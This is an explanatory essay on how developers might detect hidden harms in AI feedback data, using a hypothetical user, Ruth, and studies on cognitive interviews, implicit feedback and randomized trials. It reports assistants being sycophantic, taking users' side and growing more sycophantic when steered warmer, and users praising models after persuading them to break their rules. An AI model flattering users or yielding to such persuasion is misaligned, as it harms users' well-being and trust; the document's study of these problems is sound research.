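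A probe can suggest an answer to the interviewee. Willis advises against asking "Did you think the question was asking just about physicians?" and suggests also mentioning the alternative, any type of health professional. Asking what kinds of people the interviewee thought the question covered is safer still, because it mentions no possible answer.

### Office workers who reported hours of heavy lifting

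Willis tested questions for the National Health Interview Survey, a large US government survey. One asked how much time people spent on "strenuous physical activities such as lifting, pushing, or pulling" on a typical workday, with options from none to more than four hours. When interviewers asked people to describe their workday, many of those who had answered "1–4 hours" turned out to be office workers who did little or no heavy work. They had understood the question, but answering "none" would have made them look inactive.

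The new version first asked whether the job required repeated strenuous activity, and asked how much time was spent on it only if the answer was yes. If the interviewers had understood the problem correctly, people would now report less heavy work. Willis and a colleague tested this prediction in three field studies of between 78 and almost 1,000 people each, and the results clearly supported it every time. Lower figures are not necessarily accurate, but these results suggest that interviews with a few volunteers can reveal a fault that affects a real survey.

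Rating forms may have the same fault. "Which response is more helpful?" implies that at least one of them helped, much as the original question implied that everyone lifts something. Researchers could first ask raters whether either response helped.

The interviewers could not fix every question. One question asked people for the main reason they had not tested their home for radon, a radioactive gas. Many had never given it much thought, but instead of saying so they tried to come up with a respectable-sounding reason. The interviewers recommended deleting the question, and the survey's sponsor agreed. Ruth might also try to come up with a respectable-sounding reason if asked to explain her rating in a text box.

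### How many interviews are enough

A round of testing often consists of five to ten interviews. Willis says that as few as four may be enough early on, and that more than 12–15 are seldom needed before revising the questions. He argues that a small sample matters less here than in a survey because the aim is to find faults, not to estimate how common they are. One person with an illness that the question does not allow for is enough to show that the question has a fault.

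This is a good argument about the problems that small samples find, but they can miss others. *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting* (Blair and Conrad, 2011) examined this with a mathematical model and a simulation based on real interviews. More interviews kept revealing more problems. According to the University of Michigan's summary, larger samples consistently revealed serious problems that small ones had missed.

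If a fault affects one rater in ten and the interviewer always spots it, ten interviews have a 65% chance of finding it. If the interviewer spots it only half the time, the chance falls to 40%. If the fault affects one rater in a hundred, the chance of finding it in ten interviews is below 10%, even if the interviewer always spots it.

Recruiting people to whom the questions apply helps a great deal. Willis mentions a trial survey of 300 households in which fewer than 12 people reached the questions on canes and wheelchairs. Earlier interviews had tested those questions on more people because the interviewers had recruited users of these devices. A developer worried about cases like Ruth's should similarly recruit people who talk to the assistant most evenings about someone close to them.

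*Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews* (Blair and Conrad, 2009) points out that interviewers can also make mistakes in detecting problems, just as people can in answering surveys. Probes that mention a specific problem are especially risky because people may agree that they had it when they did not. Volunteers are also often better educated than the people who will take the survey. For these reasons, Willis warns against assuming that a problem found in a quarter of interviews will affect a quarter of respondents.

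### Testing "Which response is more helpful?" on Ruth

Suppose Ruth has just picked answer A, which takes her side in the quarrel, over answer B, which suggests letting it drop. An interviewer asks her about the choice. The table gives some possible replies.

| Probe | What Ruth might reply | What it could reveal | How the form could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does "helpful" mean to you here? | That the answer understands her | She is rating comfort, while others may be rating information | Ask about comfort, accuracy and practical use separately |
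| What were you thinking about when you chose? | How each answer felt to read | Her rating leaves out the next day | State what period the question covers |
| Was that easy or hard to answer? | Hard, because she did not really want either tonight | The form forces a choice | Add "neither" and "can't tell" |
| Was there anything you wanted to say that did not fit? | Each answer is fine, but there is one every night | Her complaint is about a month of conversations | Add a place to comment on the conversations as a whole |

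The first probe could matter even if Ruth's ratings never varied. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. An annotator who always reads the word the same way will pass any test of consistency, so a developer needs another method, such as interviews, to find out whether annotators read it differently. Otherwise, the developer might mistake different readings of the question for different values.

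Ruth is more likely to give the last reply if she already suspects the conversations. If she blames the winter, she might well say that nothing was missing. Asking her directly whether the assistant makes her tense could suggest a false cause, as happened to the students in the soundproofed room.

The new form would be better with separate questions about her state and about the assistant. One could be how tense she has been over the past month, and a later one how useful the assistant has been. She could truthfully answer "very" to both. The developer would then have a record of her tension without asking her to explain it, although this alone would not show that the conversations caused it.

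The new questions would need their own round of interviews. People might take "over the past month" to mean "since the big quarrel", and they might not remember how tense they were three weeks ago. Willis says that three or four rounds is usually the practical limit, and that some faults will remain even then.

Some people will still need to ask what a question means. The survey researcher Frederick Conrad gives the example of someone who babysat for two families and didn't know whether that was one job or two. The interviewer explained that the survey counted it as one job with two employers. Paid annotators could similarly ask a supervisor whether "helpful" includes the next day, but Ruth has nobody to ask when she presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down late at night.

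Developers should also keep the interviews separate from the training data. In experiments, asking people for their reasons changed how they rated jam and which posters they took home, so choices made during an interview may differ from the ones people would otherwise make. Developers can use the interview choices to fix the form and then discard them.

### Asking how it happened instead of why

Cognitive interviewers mostly want to know how a person dealt with the question, while micro-phenomenological interviewers ask about the experience itself. The micro-phenomenological interview grew out of the work of the French researcher Pierre Vermersch and is based on the idea that people experience much more than they notice. Someone choosing an outfit in the morning may know that they wanted to be comfortable, but not that they pictured their feet after an hour's walk in the new shoes.

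*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) describes the method, called an elicitation interview. The interviewer helps the person choose one particular occasion, then brings them back to what they could see, hear and feel as it began. Often the person looks into empty space and talks more slowly, which the interviewer takes as a sign that they are reliving the moment. The interviewer then asks what happened next or, if the person was looking at a face, which part of it they looked at first. These questions point to a moment without suggesting what was in it. The interviewer goes over the same few seconds several times, in more detail each time, and never asks "why", because that tends to bring out justifications and general beliefs.

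Petitmengin and colleagues tested the method on choice blindness by repeating the experiment with swapped photographs of faces on 30 students, with three swaps each. After two of the swaps, they handed the student the wrong photograph and asked why the student had chosen it. After the other swap, they kept the photograph face down, interviewed the student about the choice for 17 to 45 minutes, and only then let the student turn it over.

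| When the student detected the swap | After an interview (25 swaps) | After being asked why (48 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| On seeing the photograph | 8 | 5 |
| At the end, identifying it clearly and without help | 9 | 4 |
| At the end, with weaker evidence | 3 | 7 |
| Never | 5 | 32 |

Students detected 80% of the swaps after an interview and 33% of the others. The difference is striking, because they had to remember the face for much longer when there was an interview. But the 80% includes swaps that students mentioned only at the end of the experiment, in some cases after the researchers had explained the trick. When they turned over the photograph after an interview, students objected to 32% of the swaps, compared with 10% when the researchers had only asked why. The interviews still made a clear difference, but most students did not object on the spot even after half an hour of careful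 recollection. (The paper also gives slightly different totals in another place, 24 and 46 swaps.)

The interviewer also performed the swaps, and so knew which photographs were wrong. Petitmengin and colleagues considered using an interviewer who did not know but decided against it, partly to stay close to the original experiment. They checked that the interviewer had not described the faces, and argued that an interviewer who wanted students to notice the swaps could only respond by helping them remember more carefully. This argument is not fully convincing, because an interviewer's manner can also suggest that something is wrong. Using an interviewer who didn't know about the swaps would have ruled this out.

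It is also unclear which part of the interview helped, because the experiment had no group that only recalled the photographs and none that talked for as long about something else. Petitmengin and colleagues credit the repeated requests to picture the faces again. If they are right, a much shorter memory exercise might work as well.

Many people also notice a swap and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, December 2025) reports an experiment in which 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, with eight swaps each. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, and the total was 92% when it included those they correctly picked out afterwards. Ten people never objected. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight of the ten said they had gone along with it and given reasons for choosing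 the picture in front of them.

The interviews might therefore have made students more willing to speak up, as well as better at remembering. But students staying silent can't explain the whole difference. Petitmengin and colleagues also told their students about the trick and invited them to pick out the swapped photographs, and they still missed two thirds of the swaps without an interview.

Grassi and colleagues' results matter for any interview about a product because they show that people will invent reasons to keep a conversation going smoothly, even when they know something is off. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* reports that people were more likely to mention a swap when the experimenter seemed less reliable. An interviewer who works for the developer could therefore tell Ruth at the start that the form may well have mistakes in it and that the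 purpose of the interview is to find them.

### What Ruth might recall about one evening

A micro-phenomenological interviewer would ask Ruth to choose one evening, say last Tuesday, and go back to the moment she picked up her phone. She might recall relief as she read the first lines. If the interviewer asked what happened next, she might remember that she began composing tomorrow's reply to her partner before she had finished reading, and that her shoulders had tightened. She lived through all of this but has never had a reason to mention it.

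This would help the Ruth who suspects the conversations but cannot explain why, because a friend would understand "I start arguing with him in my head while I'm reading" much more easily than "it's too understanding". The interviewer has not given her a name for the trouble, since doing so might have suggested a harm that was not there. The same memory gives the Ruth who blames the winter a clue she had overlooked, though one tense moment on a Tuesday does not explain a bad month.

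Her account could also be wrong. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, defend introspection but accept that one person's report may be flawed if researchers treat it as a complete and objective description of how that person's mind works. A developer should check whether other users describe something similar before acting on Ruth's account. The interviews also take skill and time. When Petitmengin and colleagues interviewed students, each interview took up to 45 minutes for a choice that had lasted a few seconds. Such interviews suit a small study of puzzling cases far better than routine annotation.

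### What the checks would cost

Ghafouri and colleagues set out three levels of checking for annotation projects. Cognitive interviews appear only at the most expensive level.

| Level | Estimated extra cost | Main checks | What they can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 5–10% | Annotators rate 5–8% of items twice | People who answer more or less at random |
| Targeted | 15–25% | Also reword 10–15% of items | Ratings that depend on the wording |
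| Research | 50% or more | Repeat 20–30% of items after a week or two, compare groups of annotators and interview 10–20 people | People who understand the criteria differently |

In the example for the light level, a project collects 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, so repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The estimates for the other levels are rougher. A worked example for the targeted level comes to only 7–10%, and according to one passage, the research level roughly doubles the cost.

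Much of the extra cost at the research level comes from repeated ratings and specialist analysis, and a developer could run the interviews without them. Willis estimates that each interview takes at least three hours, including preparation and writing up. Twenty interviews would take about 60 hours, or $6,000 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour. That is more than the budget in the $5,000 example, but about 1% of the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a small annotation contract. The cost of interviewing depends little on how many ratings the developer buys, so cost is a serious objection mainly for small projects.

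None of the cheaper checks would help with Ruth, because her ratings are stable. Interviews might at least reveal that she is rating comfort. They would be most useful before the developer buys the ratings, because if the form doesn't ask about the next day, none of the ratings will cover it.

### A feedback form that guides the user

A developer can also build some of the interviewer's help into the feedback form. In *Incorporating User Feedback into Post-Training LLM Improvement to Promote Hermeneutical Justice*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Turgut (2025) designed an interface for people whose experiences language models often misrepresent. It gives users more guidance and control than existing forms when they comment on how accurate the model's answers are. A data-processing workflow is meant to make the method practical on a larger scale.

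Eight people with ADHD tried it, and Turgut found that it let them give more concrete and precise feedback than existing methods. Eight is a reasonable number for finding faults in a form, but too few to show reliably that one form is better than another. More precise comments would help users only if processing preserved them and they changed the model.

The design addresses the third and fourth links in Ruth's chain, finding the words and having a form that accepts them. The task is easier than Ruth's in one respect, because a person with ADHD can compare the model's description with a life they know well. Ruth has no complaint about the answers' accuracy. A guided form could help her describe what happens when she reads them, if it asked about more than whether the assistant was right.

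### Causes that nobody perceived

The guidance in all these methods relies on something the person already has, such as a reading of the question, a half-remembered moment or a complaint they had nowhere to raise, so it cannot help them recall a cause they never perceived. Even a skilled interviewer could not have got Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers to remember being swayed by the position of the stockings, because they never experienced being swayed by it.

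Willis found a simpler example of this limit when interviewers asked parents about their toddlers' vaccinations. Without written records, the parents knew very little, and this could not be fixed by asking better questions. Willis thinks one use of testing is to find out which questions people cannot answer.

An interviewer could probably establish that Ruth was absorbed in the quarrel on Tuesday night and tense on Wednesday morning, because she can remember both. But she has no memory of the first causing the second, and she cannot know from memory how Wednesday would have gone if she had put the phone away.

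## Finding needs that people do not state

Ruth cannot recall a cause she never perceived, but her behavior may offer clues to it. Design and market researchers have long used such clues, because customers rarely ask for something they have never seen or have learned to live without. They call a need latent if people do not state it when asked but reveal it through their behavior, or through their response once somebody meets it.

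### Watching people and collecting episodes

In the 1990s Karen Holtzblatt and Hugh Beyer popularised a method called contextual inquiry. A researcher sits with someone for a couple of hours while they do their normal work, asks about things as they happen, and offers interpretations for the person to correct. One customer told them he never used a manual's index because what he wanted was never in it, but he could not explain further. When they watched him look things up, they saw that he searched for words from his own line of work, while the index listed parts of the system.

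The evidence for contextual inquiry is mostly stories like this, told by people who teach the method. These stories show that watching people can reveal things that asking them did not, but not how often this happens. A researcher watching Ruth at home would probably learn less, because the harm comes the next day and few people would confide in an assistant with a stranger watching.

The critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan described in 1954, relies on people's memories. The researcher asks each person for one specific event that went especially well or badly, what led up to it, what the person did and what happened as a result, then sorts many such accounts into groups. In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones analysed 460 accounts of errors with aircraft controls. In about half, the pilot had mistaken one control for another, such as the landing gear lever for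 the wing flap lever. A pilot who made that mistake once might reasonably blame his own carelessness, and only someone who read hundreds of accounts could see that the cockpits were badly designed.

This is encouraging for harms that people cannot trace to a cause, since no pilot had to work out the cause. But each pilot had a memorable event to report. Ruth has had thirty pleasant evenings but a bad month. If a researcher asked her for an incident, she would probably describe a quarrel.

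### Asking about features

In laddering, an interviewer starts with a feature that someone likes and keeps asking why it matters or what it leads to. In a snack study described by Thomas Reynolds and Jonathan Gutman, one person preferred flavoured crisps because their strong taste meant eating fewer of them, which meant not getting fat, having a better figure and, finally, feeling more self-esteem. Asking only which crisps people like would not have revealed the link to self-esteem.

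The weakness of laddering is that people can always produce another reason, as the shoppers with the stockings did. Asking Ruth what happens next would be safer than asking why something matters to her. She might say that a kind answer makes her feel understood and that she then knows what to say to her partner. If she adds that they have the argument again the next evening, that would be a useful clue.

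In 1984, the Japanese quality researcher Noriaki Kano and his colleagues introduced paired questions, asking customers how they would feel if a product had a feature and how they would feel if it did not. The combination of answers shows what kind of need the feature meets.

| With the feature | Without it | Type of need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I like it | I don't mind | Attractive | A remote control on an early television |
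| I like it | I dislike it | The more, the better | Low fuel consumption |
| I expect it | I dislike it | Must-be | Working brakes |

Customers seldom mention working brakes when asked what they want, but their answers to Kano's second question, about how they would feel without a feature, show how much brakes matter to them. The researcher still has to think of the feature first. More worryingly, Kano's table would classify taking Ruth's side as something the assistant should do more of, because she likes it when the assistant does this and would dislike it if it did not.

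In 1986, Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, proposed studying "lead users", people who have a need months or years before most of the market and would gain a lot from a solution, so they often build one themselves. The researcher identifies a trend, finds the people furthest ahead on it, turns their improvised fixes into a product concept and tests it on ordinary customers. When von Hippel and Glen Urban surveyed users of software for designing circuit boards, 87% of the lead users had built their own system, compared with 1% of the others. Most of the people they later asked preferred a concept developed with lead users to the products on sale.

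Von Hippel later co-wrote a study at the manufacturer 3M that projected annual sales of $146 million after five years for the average lead-user project, compared with $18 million for a conventional one. These figures were forecasts, but the evidence for lead users is still better than that for the other methods because it includes comparisons.

Lead users may also be the best people to study when looking for harms. Someone a few months ahead of Ruth might already tell the assistant to answer as if her partner had written the message, or might refuse to discuss him with it after ten at night. A developer could search for such workarounds and ask users what prompted them.

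### Why harms are harder to confirm than needs

A company can check whether it has found a real need by offering a product that meets it and seeing whether customers are delighted, or at least buy it. But removing a harm may not please anyone. If the assistant stopped taking Ruth's side, she would probably miss the sympathy that evening and might rate the assistant lower.

A harm may show only in workarounds, avoidance or quitting, all of which can have innocent explanations. Someone may stop using the assistant because it wore her out, or because she made up with her partner and no longer needs it. Quitting also removes people from the data. If the people hurt most by the conversations tend to leave, the remaining users will look more satisfied as a group even though the assistant has not improved. Ruth has not quit, avoided anything or improvised a workaround, so these signs would not reveal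 any harm to her.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 question people about what they wanted, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 might invent an example for the person to judge, ask a yes-or-no question, or ask an open question, such as which hobbies the person enjoys and why. After up to five minutes of questioning, GPT-4 used the answers to predict the person's choices in new cases.

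Each of the 388 participants dealt with one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. In 6 of 10 comparisons, GATE's predictions were better than those based on people's written descriptions of their preferences. On a measure that also rewarded speed, they were better in 7 of 10. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in all three subjects, although the difference was not statistically clear for stealing bread.

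The email task shows why written descriptions can fail. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Predictions based on people's descriptions in this task were slightly worse than predictions made with no information, though the difference could have been chance. Being questioned by GPT-4 did not noticeably change people's later choices, whereas giving reasons did in the jam and poster experiments.

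More recent work suggests that the order of questions matters. In an example from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), one model began with general questions about restaurants and soon discovered that the user avoided spicy food. Another immediately asked about particular dishes and spent two turns on unproductive questions.

That user's preference was latent only in that nobody had asked about it yet. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same simplification. A trained model asks a simulated user up to ten questions. The simulated user looks for each answer in a written profile and replies "No Preference" if it isn't there. A profile in Ruth's own words would say that she finds the conversations comforting, and no series of questions could get anything else from it.

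AI interviewers can at least collect plenty of material from real people. In *Can AI interview?*, Rogers and Carlsen (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI system or a trained but inexperienced human interviewer. The two kinds of interview took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text. The researchers detected no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students, they could have missed a fairly large one. Only students talking to the AI skipped questions.

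*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) also compared AI and human interviewers. The AI covered more themes in three of the interview's four parts, for example 7.3 compared with 6.1 on how people came to buy a product. Human interviewers got deeper answers in a short part about when people used the product and how they felt about it. This is one result from market research, but an interviewer would most need to ask Ruth about her feelings.

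### Finding what drives the choices in a dataset

A developer who already has thousands of recorded choices can look for patterns in them without questioning anyone. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, do this without deciding beforehand which patterns to look for. Their method has four steps:

1. A program converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other.
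2. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from only 32 features, using about four for each pair. With so few allowed, each feature tends to match something a person would recognise.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description against 300 further pairs.
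4. A statistical model estimates how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

They applied it to seven public datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features predicted people's choices with a score of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a full reward model. A few readable features thus achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

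In one dataset, some annotators explained their choices in writing. Their explanations matched at least one of the features present in the pair 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen absent features. The features seem to capture some of the annotators' actual reasons, but in the other 40% of cases either the method or the annotator's explanation missed something.

On LMArena, a website where the public votes between two anonymous answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this refusal feature was strongest, one answer had correctly refused a harmful request and the other had often complied. When Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in 1,000 of these pairs, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46%, where guessing would give 25%. Its general performance did not fall.

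Other results come closer to Ruth's problem. In one dataset, people were 12 points more likely to choose an answer that was optimistic and left out criticism. In Anthropic's public dataset, people preferred direct advice to clarifying questions by 7 points. If people like Ruth were choosing answers partly because those answers took their side, this method could reveal that preference even if nobody had thought to look for it.

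It could do so only if the answers in a pair differed in that respect. If both answers always take Ruth's side, her choices cannot show what she thinks of answers that do so. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those that people express in it. The first three steps need no human choices, so a developer could find such a gap before paying annotators.

They also warn that these features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. In one dataset, answers that mentioned sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that annotators disliked these mentions because they were irrelevant to the questions. A reward model might still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability where they are relevant.

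### How annotators read

How annotators read might reveal hesitation that their choices do not show. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the on-screen text so that 300 people had to move the mouse over it to read it. They gave each of 1,000 pairs of answers to three people.

In 54% of trials, people went back to something they had already read, most often the answer they went on to choose. They tended to skip the ends of answers, especially answers they rejected, so a developer can't assume that a warning in the last paragraph influenced the choice.

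People who disagreed with one another went back and forth between the two answers more often, which suggests indecision. They also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315 for those who agreed. These differences are too small to reveal much about any one choice, and using the mouse slowed people down. The trace also wouldn't show whether Ruth reread a line because it comforted her or because it troubled her. Still, an interviewer with time for only twenty interviews could start with the cases where someone went back and forth.

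### Signals in ordinary conversations

Most users never rate an answer, but their next message may show what they thought of it. Much of the research uses WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

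Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used a broader definition of feedback, which includes rephrasing a request or asking for something the answer left out. They labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in roughly nine out of ten follow-ups. The sample was small, but the gap is mostly due to the definition. For example, a request to label the axis of a chart might be a complaint or simply the next step.

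Automatic detection is unreliable. In the full conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled, only 61% of the messages their detector flagged contained feedback, and it missed 64% of the messages that did. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used a better standard, the users' own labels of which answers dissatisfied them. The best detector scored about 33% on a measure where guessing would score 17.8%. A similar model given only the assistant's answer, without anything the user wrote afterwards, scored 32%.

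Users' messages are hard to interpret because people express dissatisfaction in different ways. In English, a sudden change in someone's style was a useful sign. But one dissatisfied user wrote only "10 more" and then "5 more". A Japanese user who repeated a request about a television programme was not dissatisfied. The signs that worked in English did not carry over well to Polish, Spanish or Japanese, though the samples in those languages were small.

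Other users leave without complaining. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used AI models to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The models found failures in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The most common pattern was "the walkaway". In the definition reprinted in *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), the user stops writing even though their goal is unresolved and the last answer does not fully address it.

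The 79% figure calls for caution because in most of these conversations the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain in the chat. In longer conversations, 50% of failures had no overt sign. The two AI annotators agreed 94% of the time when they worked from the same summary of each conversation, but agreement fell to 86% when they read the conversations directly.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single messages. The failure rate dropped from about 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so the test could not show whether people would have complained.

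Developers do not agree on what it means when a user leaves a conversation. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that gives an abrupt exit the same full weight as a thumbs-down, while Potts and Sudhof treat leaving as a sign that ordinary monitoring fails to detect. A user who got what she needed may also leave without saying thank you.

Over longer periods, friction does seem to precede quitting. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 students. Students tended to use ChatGPT less the week after they revised prompts or expressed frustration more often, but more the week after it apologised more often. The researchers think students valued having mistakes corrected, though one student gave up on a debugging conversation after 15 apologies and no working fix. The sample was small and the study was not an experiment, so it does not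 establish what made students stay or leave.

### Training on what users write next

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) already train models on these signals. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a model re-evaluates its old answer after seeing the user's next message. If someone asked for only a yes or no and complains about getting a sentence, the extra words become less likely the second time, and training makes them less likely in future answers. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised one model's score from 49.3 to 51.9 on a general test and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions.

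The method needs a follow-up message from the user, so the researchers dropped about 6,000 conversations that ended after one answer. Users who left in disgust at that point therefore had no effect on the model.

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 examples of users' reactions, and it performed about as well as conventional ones. But some users had complained when the assistant rightly refused a dangerous request. The researchers found and corrected 572 labels based on such complaints. Without those corrections, the model's score on a test of proper refusals fell from 90.4 to 28.5. Liu and colleagues found the opposite error, where some users praised a model after persuading it to break its rules. When they trained models on improved answers to users' complaints, the results were mixed.

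Peng and colleagues also count a relevant follow-up question as a mild sign of satisfaction. That makes sense when someone is learning about volcanoes, but Ruth asks relevant follow-up questions every night, so their system would record thirty evenings of positive engagement.

### What drives a choice and what does harm

If GPT-4 questioned Ruth for five minutes, it might predict very accurately that she would choose the answer that takes her side. That would be a success by GATE's measure, which is whether the model predicts people's own choices. An analysis of her choices might also find that she picks answers because they take her side. Neither result would show that such answers make her tense.

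Movva and colleagues saw the LMArena votes as a problem because they already believed that a model should refuse dangerous requests. Somebody who thought otherwise could read the same votes as evidence that models refuse too much. Developers have no such belief to rely on when a harm is less familiar. They might find that people like sympathetic answers and reasonably conclude that sympathy is good for people.

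These methods can still narrow the search. If taking the user's side strongly affects people's choices, it is worth varying in an experiment that measures how they feel the next day. A few users' odd workarounds might suggest what else to vary.

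## Tracing a harm to its cause by comparing groups of users

Suppose a developer suspects that people become tense when an assistant always takes their side. The developer could build a second version that does this less often, randomly give each user one of the two versions, and ask everyone a month later how tense they have been. Users don't have to know what is making them tense or mention the assistant. Some may blame the winter, but winter is equally long for both groups. If the groups are large, chance will spread unhappy relationships and demanding jobs about evenly between them, so the assistant almost certainly caused any clear difference in average tension.

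### Why a group can reveal what one person cannot

Say that people rate their tension from 0 to 100 and that taking their side adds 2 points. Ruth could not notice this, since her tension changes by more than that between a good day and a bad one. People also differ a great deal from one another. If the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 20 points, about a third of people will be more than 20 points away from the average. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people a trial needs:

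people per group = 16σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference the developer wants to detect. With σ = 20 and δ = 2, the trial needs 16 × 400 / 4, or 1,600, people per group. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate.

Detecting a 1-point difference would take four times as many people, or 6,400 per group. Measuring everyone's tension at the start and adjusting for it would roughly halve the number needed, if first and last ratings have a correlation of 0.7. A large developer has easily enough users for such a trial, though persuading them to answer the questions may be harder.

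The 2-point example is a tenth of a standard deviation, and researchers have found several effects in real trials that are no larger.

### Four weeks with a warm or a cold assistant

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how hard an assistant tried to befriend people. They used a steering vector, which is a list of numbers added to a model's internal calculations while it processes a conversation. Adding it to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, made the model warm, humorous and inclined to express emotions. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to give people different doses of friendliness, as in a drug trial. Written instructions would have been easier, but users can get a model to ignore them.

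The main trial began with 2,028 adults in the UK, who each talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal matters or UK politics. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones in the main trial. Every row except the last uses a scale from 0 to 100.

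| Measure | Warm compared with cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | 11 points higher at first | Advantage shrank to 4 points |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | No clear change in the gap |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6 points higher on average | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Feeling understood by it | 10 points higher on average | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
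| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher at the end | – |
| Emotional health | No difference | – |

By the twentieth session, people liked the warm versions somewhat less than at first and the cold ones more. Developers who collect ratings after one conversation are therefore collecting them when a warm assistant's advantage is greatest.

The rising sadness is harder to interpret. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose the assistant, and being sorry that something pleasant is ending is not much of a harm. But the warm versions produced no gain in emotional health to offset the sadness, and the uncertainty in that result was only about a twentieth of a standard deviation in either direction.

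People who talked about their feelings for a month finished with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. Ruth's case is similar, and the researchers found this difference without asking anyone what had caused their mood. But the emotional conversations may not have done any damage. People who discussed politics for a month were better off than people who had only one session, while those who discussed their feelings were about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity, but the comparison with single-session users is weaker because they did not assign people to the two trials at random.

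A trial like this shows which version of the model made a difference, but not which feature of that version was responsible. The steering vector that changed the model's warmth also changed its sycophancy. In separate tests, sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% between the coldest and warmest settings, which were slightly more extreme than any used in the trial. To find out whether warmth or sycophancy mattered, a developer would need versions that varied one without the other.

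### How a month of use changes what people prefer

Growing interest in AI companionship raises a further problem for preference data, because using an assistant may change what people want from it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this with OpenAI in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human. They could say yes to both.

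Among all participants, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The study had no group without AI, so other events that month could explain part of this shift. The comparison between topics is more informative.

| Topic | Would choose AI: before → after | Would choose a human: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
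| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The personal and impersonal groups already differed by 11 points at the start, which is more than chance would normally produce with about 330 people in each. Shi and colleagues analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and losing the rest may have made the groups less alike. They adjusted for people's initial preference for AI, which helps, but other differences could remain. They also asked people what they would choose but did not track whom they actually turned to.

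Some people may come to prefer an AI for personal matters because they have found it good at them, so the preference is not necessarily a harm. But if the shift is real, a developer should not treat the approval of long-term users as independent evidence that the assistant suits them. Ruth's thirtieth thumbs-up may partly reflect a taste she developed over the first twenty-nine conversations.

### Paying people to stop

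Researchers can also pay a random selection of a product's existing users to give it up. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These people spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported greater well-being.

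After the experiment ended, the participants continued to use Facebook less and valued it less than before. Their earlier willingness to use it had apparently overstated its value to them.

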